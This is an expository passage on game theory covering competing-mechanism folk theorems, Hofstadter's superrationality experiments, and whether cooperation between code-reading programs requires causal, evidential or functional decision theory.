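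Even a buyer acting alone has reason to doubt naming $10, because naming $0 never leads to a higher price and leads to a lower one if exactly one of the other two buyers also names $0. The sellers can fix this by agreeing on $9. Naming $9 is then sometimes the better choice, because it can prevent a disagreement that would raise the price to $10. Two buyers would still gain by switching to $0 together.

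The problem is more obvious in an example from Yamashita's working paper. Two retailers each need components from the same two manufacturers to make a product that sells for 10. Retailer 1 normally pays each manufacturer 1, which just covers the cost, and keeps 8. If both manufacturers report that retailer 2 is "deviating", retailer 1 produces nothing and pays each of them 10. Retailer 2 can't lure them away, because he would have to pay more than 20 for components that bring in 10. But the manufacturers could make a false report together and collect 10 each for nothing, so the equilibrium depends on each expecting the other not to report falsely.

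Agents may also be unable to report. Buyers in auctions and job seekers usually deal with one principal at a time, while Yamashita's agents communicate with all of them. Attar, Campioni and colleagues (2019), in *Competing Mechanisms and Folk Theorems*, study agents who can talk only to the principal they deal with. One of their examples has these payoffs, with principal 1's first:

| | Principal 2 helps | Principal 2 cheats | Principal 2 withdraws |
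|---|---|---|---|
| **Principal 1 helps** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Principal 1 harms** | 1, −1 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Principal 1 withdraws** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Either principal can hold the other to 0 by withdrawing, so the usual folk theorem would allow an equilibrium in which both help and get 1 each. There are three agents, but only agent 1 deals with principal 1. If principal 2 cheats, agent 1 gets 2 if principal 1 keeps helping, and loses 2 if she stops. He therefore sends whatever message makes her keep helping. The other two agents can't contradict him, so principal 2 cheats and gets 2. Attar and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium of this game both principals get 0, however many messages the agents can choose from.

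In their other example, the bound depends on the available messages because agents choose whom to deal with. When the agents can only choose a principal, principal 2 gets 10 in every equilibrium in which the principals don't randomise over mechanisms. If one agent can send one extra message to principal 1, principal 2 can get any payoff from 0 to 10.

Another complaint is that the theorems permit too much. If every price from $0 to $10 is an equilibrium price, the theory doesn't predict what the sellers will charge. Peters and Troncoso Valverde themselves find it surprising that requiring private communication rules out almost nothing. Szentes accepts that his contracts allow competition as well as collusion, but still proposes banning contracts on contracts because they make collusion possible. He cites a 1991 study by Hess and Gerstner of two supermarket chains in North Carolina, which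 found that prices became coordinated after one chain promised to match competitors' prices. Most studies of promises to *beat* competitors' prices find no such effect. This evidence concerns price clauses that refer to rivals directly, so it doesn't show whether customers would keep up a cartel by voting.

### Telling only one agent

A principal can also defend herself by making one agent unwilling to join in a punishment. *Keeping the Agents in the Dark* (Attar, Campioni and colleagues, 2025) allows *private disclosures*, in which a principal tells some agents more than others about how her mechanism will work.

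In their main example, principal 1 chooses between actions a and b, and principal 2 between c and d. The situation is equally likely to be "low" or "high", and only agents 1 and 2 know which. Agent 3 doesn't. Principal 1 loses whatever principal 2 gains, and all three agents have the same payoff. The table gives principal 2's payoff first and then each agent's:

| | Low: principal 2 plays c | Low: principal 2 plays d | High: principal 2 plays c | High: principal 2 plays d |
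|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Principal 1 plays a** | 5, 8 | 5, 1 | 6, 4.5 | 6, 4.5 |
| **Principal 1 plays b** | 6, 4.5 | 6, 4.5 | 5, 1 | 5, 8 |

To hold principal 2 to a payoff of 5, principal 1 must play *a* when the situation is low and *b* when it is high. She has to learn the situation from the agents. With ordinary mechanisms the agents can tell her, and principal 2's equilibrium payoff can be anything from 5 to 5.5.

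Now suppose principal 2 draws her action at random, choosing c three quarters of the time, and tells only agent 1 the result. If the situation is low and she has drawn d, agent 1 gets 1 if the punishment goes ahead and 4.5 if it doesn't, so he will prevent it if he can. The same is true if the situation is high and she has drawn c. To keep principal 2's payoff at 5, principal 1 must therefore ignore agent 1, and agent 3 can't tell her anything about the situation.

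That leaves agent 2, who knows the situation but not the draw. When the situation is low, he expects ¾ · 8 + ¼ · 1 = 6.25 from a and 4.5 from b, so he is willing to have principal 2 punished. When the situation is high, he expects 4.5 from a but only ¾ · 1 + ¼ · 8 = 2.75 from b, the punishment, so he steers principal 1 towards a, and principal 2 gets 6. Attar and colleagues prove that with private disclosures principal 2 gets at least 5⅙ in every equilibrium.

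If principal 2 told agents 1 and 2 the same thing, principal 1 could check their reports against each other, and a punishment that holds principal 2 to 5 would again be possible. Reading principal 2's mechanism, as Szentes's principals could, doesn't help principal 1 either. She would learn from it that principal 2 is going to draw an action and inform agent 1, but not whether the situation is low or high.

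Private disclosures can also make new outcomes possible. In a second example, two principals want to match their actions to each other and to the agents' types. One principal sends each agent a signal that reveals nothing by itself but reveals her action when combined with the other agents' signals. The agents pass the signals on, so the second principal learns the action while no single agent knows it. Ordinary mechanisms can't achieve this outcome, even with the universal messages of Epstein and Peters.

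Attar and colleagues therefore prove a new general result to replace the one from 1999. Each principal sends every agent a private signal and asks each agent to report their type and the signals they received from the other principals. One round of signals and one round of reports can produce every equilibrium outcome that longer exchanges could.

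## Superrationality: cooperation from identical reasoning

In every arrangement so far, someone learns what the players have committed to: programs read texts, states read laws, and buyers compare sellers' offers. According to an older argument, two players can cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma without this information, because each knows the other thinks the same way.

According to J. V. Howard, Anatol Rapoport put this argument forward in 1966. Howard compares the players to two good students doing the same sum. The best-known version comes from Douglas Hofstadter's 1983 column in *Scientific American*, which he reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985) with an account of what happened when he tried the argument out. He calls players who reason this way *superrational*.

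### The argument step by step

1. The game is symmetric. Both players have the same actions, and if they swap actions, they swap payoffs.
2. Both players are ideal reasoners who decide by reasoning alone. Each knows this about the other, knows that the other knows it, and so on.
3. If reasoning settles what to do in a situation, it settles it in the same way for every ideal reasoner in that situation.
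4. Reasoning does settle what to do in this game.
5. So either both players cooperate or both defect.
6. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.
7. So reasoning tells each of them to cooperate.

To support step 3, Hofstadter imagines two schoolchildren on opposite sides of the United States who divide 507 by 13. Both get 39, although they have never been in contact.

Someone who recommends defecting can accept the first six steps and dispute step 7. Their argument, that defecting is better for each player whatever the other does, also gives both players the same answer.

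### Twenty letters

Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and asked each to make a single choice, C or D, that would count against each of the other nineteen players. For each pairing, the magazine would pay the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs in dollars. Each friend would earn $57 if all twenty cooperated and $19 if all defected. He told them to earn as much as possible for themselves, not to try to beat the others, and not to consult anyone.

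Fourteen defected and six cooperated. Each defector earned 6 × $5 + 13 × $1 = $43, and each cooperator earned 5 × $3 = $15. Hofstadter had expected a majority to cooperate.

None of the cooperators whose reasons Hofstadter reports used his argument. One tossed a coin, one preferred being cheated to cheating, and one didn't want to appear in print as a defector. Scott Buresh, who defected, came closer to the argument. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed that the others were like him, and so expected six or seven cooperators. His forecast was right, and he used it to calculate that defecting would earn him about three times as much as cooperating.

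The twenty bright people in the trial didn't all reach the same answer, so the argument's premises didn't hold for them. Given what the others did, each player would earn more by defecting than by cooperating. Any of the six cooperators could have earned 5 × $5 + 14 × $1 = $39 by defecting, while a defector who switched would have earned only $18. Hofstadter points out that the defectors would have done better if everyone had cooperated, but none of them could have brought that about alone.

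The trial can't show what ideal reasoners would do. In his letter, Hofstadter described the recipients only as all about equally bright, and he later wished he had stressed their rationality. The players were also twenty of his friends, playing for small sums, so their choices are a poor guide to how people in general would act.

Even a little doubt about the others can end cooperation. In a game that the mathematician Bob Wolf suggested to Hofstadter, twenty people each sit in front of a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anybody does, those who held back get nothing. Nobody gains by pushing if all the others hold back. But if each of the other nineteen has a 12% chance of pushing, the chance that they all hold back is less than 9%, so holding back earns only about $88 on average, less than the $100 from pushing. A player who catches herself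 hesitating has reason to think the others are hesitating too, which makes her more likely to push. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt".

### Choosing the same probability

Identical reasoners can also settle on the same mixed strategy. If both players in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate with probability p and draw separately, each expects

1 + 3p − p².

Each player's expected payoff increases with p, their shared probability of cooperating, up to p = 1, so superrational players cooperate with certainty. If the lone defector's payoff were 7 instead of 5, superrational players would each defect with probability 1/6, which gives them the highest equal expected payoff they can get by randomizing independently.

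Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018), in *Superrational types*, define the idea for any symmetric game. A mixed strategy σ* is superrational if

uᵢ(σ*, ..., σ*) ≥ uᵢ(σ, ..., σ)

for every player i and every mixed strategy σ. They prove that every symmetric game with finitely many actions has at least one.

Some games give superrational players nothing unless they randomise. Hofstadter imagines a trillionaire who writes to twenty people who can't contact one another. Anyone may reply by telegram, and a person who replies wins a billion dollars if nobody else does. If everyone replies, nobody wins, and the same is true if nobody replies. If each replies with probability p, each wins with probability

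p(1 − p)¹⁹.

The derivative is (1 − p)¹⁸(1 − 20p), so the best choice is p = 1/20. Each player can roll a twenty-sided die and reply only if it shows an agreed face. Somebody then wins about 38% of the time, and each player's chance is about 1.9%.

A player whose die shows the wrong face may want to reply anyway, since she can't win otherwise. Hofstadter answers that someone who ignores the die never really decided to follow it. For people with less willpower, he suggests a button that rolls the die and immediately acts on the result. Ordinary players would need a commitment device like this button.

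Hofstadter also ran a real lottery for his readers. The prize was $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries, and readers could claim as many entries as they liked on one postcard. He guessed that 10,000 people had thought seriously about the column. If each had rolled a 6,667-sided die and entered once only when it showed an agreed face, the expected prize would have been nearly $520,000. He received more than 2,000 cards and letters. Just over half, 1,133, claimed a single entry, and these alone would have cut the prize to about $883. Fourteen claimed a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros), and others defined even larger numbers, so the prize was practically zero. Each defector in the letter trial cost each of the others a few dollars, but a single greedy entrant in the lottery could wipe out the whole prize.

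### Players who should act differently

Acting alike isn't always good for the players. Tohmé and Viglizzo give a symmetric game in which both players get 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. Superrational players each toss a coin to choose an action, and get ½ on average. They would get 1 each if they could coordinate on different actions, but identical reasoners have no way to decide who should take which.

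In games that aren't symmetric, there may be no superrational strategy at all. Suppose a couple choose between boxing and ballet. If they go together, each gets 2 from their own favourite and 1 from the other's, and if they go separately, both get 0. Among the strategies they could share, always choosing boxing is best for one of them and always choosing ballet is best for the other. Tohmé and Viglizzo conclude that the game has no superrational solution. (The probabilities they calculate, 1/3 and 2/3, give each player the lowest expected payoff, not the highest, but the conclusion is correct.)

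However, this conclusion depends on how we name the actions. If we call them "my favourite" and "your favourite", the game is symmetric. Identical reasoners would then choose each action with probability ½ and get ¾ on average, which is less than a player gets when both go to the other player's favourite event.

Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, extends superrationality to asymmetric games without requiring the players to act alike. He assumes that the players are rational and predict each other correctly, and that this would still have been the case if either had chosen differently. His players don't randomise, and they are never indifferent between two outcomes. The solution, which he calls the *Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium*, comes from repeating two steps:

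- For each of a player's actions, find the worst payoff it could bring among the outcomes that remain. The highest of these is what the player can guarantee.
- Delete every outcome that gives some player less than that player's guarantee.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can at first guarantee 1 by defecting, so we delete the two outcomes in which a lone cooperator gets 0. Row now gets 3 in the only remaining outcome in which she cooperates, so she can guarantee 3. The same holds for Column, so we delete mutual defection, and only mutual cooperation remains.

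One of Fourny's asymmetric examples has these payoffs:

| | Column: left | Column: centre | Column: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: top** | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| **Row: middle** | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| **Row: bottom** | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

"Bottom" is best for Row whatever Column does, so the only Nash equilibrium is bottom and right, with payoffs of 5 and 6.

In the first round, the worst payoffs from Row's three actions are 1, 0 and 5, so she can guarantee herself 5. Column's three actions have worst payoffs of 0, 2 and 3, so he can guarantee himself 3. Only (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6) give both players at least this much. In the second round, only these three outcomes are considered, so Row can guarantee herself 6 by playing "top" and Column can guarantee himself 8 by playing "left". Only (6, 8) meets both guarantees, and both players prefer it to the Nash equilibrium.

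If Column stayed with "left", Row could get 7 by switching to "bottom". Fourny rules this out because Column would have foreseen the switch and would not have played "left" for a payoff of 0.

He proves that a game has at most one such equilibrium and that no other outcome is better for both players. When a symmetric game has one, it is the outcome Hofstadter's argument leads to. In a test of 12 million games with three actions per player, about 9 million had such an equilibrium.

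The game of chicken has none. Two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 2. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. If neither swerves, both get 0. Once we delete the crash, going straight guarantees each driver 3, but no outcome gives 3 to both. Under Hofstadter's principle, both would swerve.

Fourny notes that the players only have to believe in perfect prediction to act on it. But a false belief can lower a player's payoff. If Row plays "top" against an ordinary opponent who expects "bottom" and therefore plays "right", she gets 4 instead of 5.

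### The fallacy of the twins

Ken Binmore calls the symmetry argument the fallacy of the twins, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy refers readers to his long 1994 rebuttal. The objection is that even if Row and Column are certain to choose alike, neither controls the other's choice. Row can pick only her own action, so she can't choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If Column is going to cooperate, Row would get 5 by defecting. Sidney Nagel, one of the twenty friends, wanted to cooperate and lost sleep over the letter, but defected for this reason.

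Hofstadter's arithmetic example shows where step 7 goes wrong. Both children write 39 because 39 is correct. If the girl made a mistake and wrote 49, the boy would still write 39. Likewise, by step 3, *correct* reasoning leads both players to the same answer, but Row can't infer from this what Column would do if she reasoned badly. If defecting is the correct answer, cooperating would be a mistake, and Row has no reason to expect Column to make it too. So she can't rely on "if I cooperate, he will cooperate" until she knows that cooperating is correct, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

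Hofstadter replies that he never claimed one player influences the other. He says the word "choice" is misleading, because the players are working out an answer. Suppose the others' answers to the division problem are already in sealed envelopes, and you correct your own answer from 49 to 39. The answers in the envelopes don't change, but you now expect them to be 39. Similarly, once Row has worked out what reason requires, she knows what Column has written.

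He adds that planning to exploit a cooperator is self-defeating. If Row has a good reason to defect because Column will cooperate, then Column has the same reason to defect and won't cooperate. This is true, but it only shows that Row can't expect to get 5. Those who recommend defecting expect both players to defect and get 1 each.

The defence is stronger if Column is an exact replica of Row, a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. Replicas share mistakes as well as correct answers, just as two copies of a faulty calculator would give the same wrong answer. Fourny describes a similar thought experiment by Richard Shiffrin and colleagues, in which one person makes both players' choices and, between them, takes a drug that erases her memory of the first. *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes Hofstadter to mean that people have physical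 decision routines and can reason about how similar these are.

This defence covers far fewer cases than the original argument, which was about any two ideal reasoners. It also doesn't settle what makes an act rational. Row's choice is excellent evidence of what her replica will do but doesn't cause the replica's choice, so she should cooperate according to evidential decision theory and defect according to causal decision theory.

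### Superrational players and clique programs

A clique program also cooperates because the other player is the same, but it checks the other program's text. A superrational player observes nothing and has to rely on a belief about the other's reasoning. If the belief is false, she may get 0, which never happens to a clique program. But she doesn't need the other player to think in the same words, whereas two differently worded clique programs defect against each other.

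Program equilibrium and superrationality also differ in what a deviator gets. A player who replaces a clique program with a defector gets 1, whereas a player who defects against a superrational cooperator gets 5. Hofstadter answers that such a player was never superrational, but this doesn't help the cooperator. Mutual cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the program game but not of the base game, however similar the players are. Fourny instead emphasizes that nothing in a program game ensures that the two programs would still have matched if one player had submitted a different one.

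Programs can support many more outcomes than superrationality can. Tennenholtz's construction covers unequal bargains, such as the one that gives the players 4 and 1.5, while superrational players in a symmetric game always get equal expected payoffs. In fight-or-relinquish, superrational players would each get 3⅛, compared with 5 from a binding fair lottery.

But superrationality, unlike the folk theorem, narrows the choice of outcome. In the earlier choice between the even text, Row's text and Column's text, if both players favour themselves, or both favour the other, their texts differ and they get only 1 each. Identical reasoners would therefore both submit the even text and get 3. Row doesn't need step 7 here, because once she expects Column to submit the even text, submitting it too is her best reply. However, identical reasoning doesn't determine which of several equally good wordings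 of the program to use, so the players would still have to agree on one.

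## Whether cooperation between programs needs a non-causal decision theory

Exact replicas were the best case for superrationality, and even there the argument ended in a dispute about what makes an act rational. Clique programs are exact replicas too, but the dispute matters less than one would expect to whether their cooperation makes sense, because it only concerns someone who is still deciding after the other side has finished reading their program.

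### The dilemma against a copy

Suppose Row plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of herself, and neither can see or influence what the other does.

*Causal decision theory* judges an act by what it would cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an outcome's probability may depend on the act, but only causally, not merely evidentially. Row's act has no effect on her copy, and defecting gives her a higher payoff whatever the copy does, so under this theory she should defect.

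*Evidential decision theory* judges an act by how good the news of it would be. If the copy does the same as Row with probability m, whichever act she chooses, she expects

- 3m if she cooperates,
- 1 · m + 5(1 − m) = 5 − 4m if she defects.

Cooperating is better if m is above 5/7, or about 0.71. For an exact copy m is close to 1, so she should cooperate.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) proposes replacing causal and evidential decision theory with *functional decision theory*, which treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function. Row and her copy compute the same function, so she asks which output would be best if both of them produced it. She cooperates, because she gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) adds that if Row is free to cooperate or defect, she also controls the algorithm her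 copy runs, because it is the same algorithm.

The functional and evidential theories differ when a correlation has some other source. Suppose a lesion causes both a liking for cigarettes and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is then evidence of having the lesion, so evidential theory seems to advise against it. But the lesion doesn't depend on what anyone's decision function outputs, so functional theory, like causal theory, advises people who enjoy smoking to smoke.

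Philosophers mostly argue about these theories using *Newcomb's problem*. You receive a closed box and may also take a visible $1,000. The box contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected you to leave the $1,000, and nothing otherwise. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two puzzles are the same problem. In his version of the dilemma, each prisoner may take $1,000, and each gets $1,000,000 if and only if the *other* leaves his. One way to predict what a person will do is to put a replica in the same situation and watch it. The other prisoner is a less accurate replica, and Lewis allowed that a replica might also be "a pattern of bits in a computer".

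With Lewis's payoffs, leaving the $1,000 has the higher evidential value even with a poor replica, as long as the prediction is right more than 50.05% of the time. Lewis would still take the $1,000, however alike the prisoners were, because neither prisoner's choice affects whether he gets his own million.

### The programmer's choice

If Column has submitted the clique program in the program game, Row gets 3 by submitting the same text and at most 1 by submitting any other, so a causal reasoner in her position submits the clique program. This calculation is entirely causal. It holds Column's text fixed because Row can't influence it, but his program's action is an effect of what she submits, since the computer gives her file to his program, which compares the texts and acts on the result.

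The test for a Nash equilibrium also holds the other players' choices fixed, so an argument that a pair of programs is a program equilibrium never has to assume that one programmer's choice is evidence of the other's.

Row doesn't have to be sure of Column's text. Suppose she assigns probability s to his having submitted the agreed text and 1 − s to "always D". The clique program is then worth 3s + (1 − s) = 1 + 2s to her, and "always D" is worth 1, so she prefers the clique program unless s = 0, when the two are worth the same. Causal decision theory doesn't determine what she should expect of him, which is again the problem of choosing among equilibria.

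The theories can disagree if the programmers are themselves copies of each other. An evidential or functional programmer expects her copy to submit whatever she submits, so "always C" looks as good to her as the clique program, since both give 3. A causal programmer who expects her copy to submit the clique program would get 0 from "always C". So the equality test is most useful to the causal programmer, because the others could have cooperated with their copies without it.

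### The running program

Suppose both players have submitted the clique program, and the computer has compared the files and found a match, so Column's program will cooperate. If Row could then change only her own program's output, she would get 5 instead of 3, and under causal decision theory she should make the change.

In the theorem, no one makes a decision when the programs run. The row player has already chosen her program, and it follows the rule she wrote into it, "if identical, cooperate." As Filan (2026) remarks in the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, these programs don't compute expected utility at all.

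Row could try submitting a program that plays the best reply to the other program's action if the texts match, and defects otherwise. But its text differs from the clique program's, so Column's clique program defects against it and Row gets 1. If both players submit Row's new program, the texts match, but defecting is the best reply to either action, so both again get 1. A program that plays the best reply when the texts match therefore can't earn the 3.

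The philosopher Derek Parfit described a case with the same structure in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A traveller is stranded in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to town if she pays him on arrival. She has no money with her, and the driver is good at telling whether people will keep such a promise. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) values the risk of dying at −$1,000,000. Suppose the fare is $1,000.

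Once the hitchhiker is in town, paying the driver costs her $1,000 and causes nothing she wants. A causal reasoner would refuse to pay, so the driver, who foresees this, leaves her in the desert. An evidential reasoner would also be left behind, because once in town she would already know she was safe, and refusing would no longer be evidence that she wasn't. A functional reasoner gets the ride because she would pay, since the driver's prediction depends on the same decision function that she uses to decide whether to pay.

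But if the traveller can sign an irrevocable payment order in the desert, she will sign it even if she reasons causally, because her signature causes the driver to pick her up. This is *precommitment*, which means acting now to remove an option she would otherwise take later. Submitting a program is also precommitment, since the player chooses the program before it runs, as the traveller signs the order before she reaches town. It works only if the code is binding, just as the order works only if the bank won't cancel it.

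The driver doesn't need to be a mind-reader. If he judges correctly with probability q, and takes only those he expects to pay, a traveller who will pay has an expected loss of

1,000q + 1,000,000(1 − q),

and one who won't pay has an expected loss of 1,000,000q. The first loss is smaller when q is above about 0.50025. That is a reason to become a person who pays. Whether it is also a reason to pay, once in town, is what the theories disagree about.

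### An agent that others have already read

Suppose now that others can read an agent's code, but the agent never had a chance to submit a program. Its developers may have written the code without this game in mind. The other player has read the code and cooperates if and only if they predict that the agent will. The agent knows this and is still deciding what to do.

If it can still rewrite its code before the other player reads it, this is the programmer's choice again, and a causal agent rewrites it. The trouble comes when the reading is over. If the prediction is almost certainly right, the theories advise the following:

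| The agent's situation | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| **It can change the code before the reading** | commit to cooperating | commit to cooperating | commit to cooperating |
| **The reading is over, and the reader's action is unknown** | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| **The reading is over, and the agent has seen the reader cooperate** | defect | defect | cooperate |

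The evidential calculation in the second row is the same as for a copy, so cooperating has the higher expected payoff only if the reader is right more than 5/7 of the time. In the last row, the agent is in the same position as the traveller in town.

An agent that follows functional decision theory decides as if it were choosing its program before anyone had read it, a choice that Tennenholtz's players actually make. The title of *Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026) reflects this view of the theory.

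A clique program defects against any agent with a different text, however well the agent reasons, so all three theories advise that agent to defect. The agent's decision can matter only to an opponent that responds to what the agent would *do*. Barasz and colleagues prove that FairBot and PrudentBot are opponents of this kind. Both treat two programs alike if Peano arithmetic proves that the two act alike against every opponent.

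### Which agents do better

Defenders of functional decision theory point out that against reliable readers, functional agents get 3 and causal agents get 1. The same argument arises in Newcomb's problem, where those who leave the $1,000 taunt those who take it for being poor. Lewis replies in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that "the riches were reserved for the irrational", and that there was no million for him to take when he made his choice.

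Lewis concedes that his opponents can consistently reject this answer. A predictor can announce a reward for defying causal theory, as in Newcomb's problem, but nobody can announce a reward for defying *evidential* theory, because the announcement makes the rewarded act good news, and evidential theory then recommends it. Evidential reasoners therefore never see themselves as losing to a predictor who rewards irrationality, and Lewis calls the dispute a standoff. Leslie (1991) considers the same points and disagrees with Lewis. He argues that if my double is certain to throw a stone when I do, then I "quasi-cause" his throw. He grants that this isn't true causation, but thinks it is just as good for getting things done.

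In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post based on his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, Schwarz argues that the argument from results confuses what an agent should do in its current situation with which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent that will face many situations. He accepts that the engineer should count the effects of being predictable. But he thinks someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 should pay, even if a person known to refuse would probably never have been blackmailed.

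Functional decision theory isn't necessarily the engineer's best choice either, since someone might reward causal agents and punish functional ones. Defenders call such cases unfair. In a LessWrong exchange, *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a critic imagines a government that tortures everyone who accepts the theory, and the reply is that one can invent a case like this against any theory. But fairness is hard to define. Oesterheld suggests in the interview with Filan that outcomes should depend on how an agent behaves, not on which theory it runs, though he doesn't think this is enough. A clique program is unfair by this standard because it punishes an opponent for an extra space in its code. A claim that functional agents do best in fair problems therefore doesn't cover Tennenholtz's own equilibrium.

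Schwarz also describes a case with no punisher. A man values his existence but would be miserable as a father. He thinks his own father probably faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended childlessness, the man might never have been born, so it recommends that he have children and be miserable.

His alternative is to keep causal theory and change what the agent cares about. With the payoffs used here, if Row gives Column's payoff a weight w of more than 2/3 relative to her own, cooperating is better for her whatever Column does. For example, if Column cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w to her and defecting is worth 5. But she also cooperates with "always D", and then her own payoff is 0, which never happens to a clique program.

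Functional theory has a further difficulty, which Schwarz regards as serious. To compare its options, the agent has to suppose that its decision function gives an output it doesn't in fact give. This is a mathematical falsehood, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a falsehood. *Decision Theories*, a LessWrong series from 2012 that presents decision theories as entries in a tournament of programs that read each other, shows how this can go wrong in a game with one player. A program gets $1 for output *a* and $10 for output *b*. It looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I output this, I get that much", and then picks the larger amount. The following proofs are consistent with each other:

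1. The program outputs *a*.
2. If it outputs *a*, it gets $1.
3. If it outputs *b*, it gets $0.

The third statement counts as true because its first half is false. The program compares $1 with $0 and outputs *a*, which makes the first statement true. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that their theory faces new conceptual problems. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill observes that many people in the "rationality community" around LessWrong take the theory very seriously, while academic decision theorists do not.

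### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

Philosophers had argued about readable agents well before functional decision theory. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier compared two dispositions. A *straightforward maximiser* always does what is best for her given what others do. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with people she expects to cooperate in return, and otherwise defects. If everyone can see everyone's disposition, constrained maximisers get 3 from each other and straightforward maximisers get 1 from everybody, so Gauthier concluded that it is rational to become a constrained maximiser. He also held that if it is rational to have the disposition, it is rational to act on it.

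Binmore calls this the fallacy of the transparent disposition. The argument works only if people can fix their dispositions and others can see them. If both were possible, the players would be choosing dispositions and responding to each other's, which is a different game from the prisoner's dilemma.

Gauthier had a partial reply on visibility, since he needed people to be only "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing. Let p be the probability that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, q the probability that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one, and r the share of constrained maximisers in the population. With the payoffs used here, the two dispositions are worth

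- constrained: 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q,
- straightforward: 1 + 4rq.

The constrained disposition is better when p/q is greater than 2 + (1 − r)/(2r). Recognition must be more than 2.5 times as likely as being fooled if half the population is constrained, and more than 6.5 times as likely if only a tenth is.

Using programs as players meets Binmore's objection more fully, because a submitted text is fixed and the other program can read it, as Danielson's programs for studying morality already illustrated. Binmore is still right that this is a different game, but that is no objection to Tennenholtz, who says openly that he is changing the game.

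Gauthier also infers that an act is rational if it comes from a rational disposition, but this further step doesn't have the same support. Parfit had already argued that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. Someone threatened by a robber might do well to take a drug that makes him immune to threats, but that doesn't make what he does under its influence rational. Lewis and Schwarz argue the same about predictors and engineers. In a 1994 article, *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier narrowed his claim to say that carrying out a plan is rational if it leaves the agent better off than if she had never adopted the plan. The traveller in town passes this test, because she is alive and only $1,000 poorer. Colin fails it once his threat hasn't worked, because punishing Rowena's greedy split would leave him with nothing. So even if we accept Gauthier's principle, it supports keeping agreements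 but not the punishments that hurt the punisher, which some program equilibria need. Levinstein and Soares list *Assure and Threaten* among the forerunners of functional decision theory.

### What the program equilibrium literature claims

Some of this literature does come from the search for a non-causal decision theory. Barasz and colleagues, who include Yudkowsky, call the prisoner's dilemma with exchange of source code "analogous to Newcomb's problem" and say that alternatives to causal and evidential theory inspired their work. But they answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot dilemma, because perfectly reliable exchange of code is artificial and the computations may be intractably long. They claim only to have shown that a more advanced approach to decision theory is possible, not that it is practical.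 In their version of the paper, LaVictoire and colleagues state the main result as cooperation "at Nash equilibrium", a standard that a programmer who follows causal decision theory accepts.

Oesterheld has worked on both program equilibrium and non-causal decision theory, and treats them as related but partly independent. In program games, as he describes them in the interview, the people who design and deploy the AI systems make the choice. Cooperation between two copies of a language model belongs to the literature on non-causal decision theory, since neither copy has to read the other's code.

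A programmer who follows causal decision theory can also submit a program that reasons non-causally. Oesterheld's 2022 note includes a program by Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". When the program plays an exact copy of itself, both halves of this sentence mean the same thing, so the proof is trivial. Binmore rejects this inference as the fallacy of the twins when a player uses it to choose an action. But the programmer can submit the program without accepting the inference, because a copy gets 3 against it and no other program can get more.

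Tennenholtz's folk theorem doesn't require a non-causal decision theory, because the players choose programs for their causal effects and the programs then run without making any choices. A selfish agent needs such a theory to cooperate only if it can still defect after the source code has been read, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.
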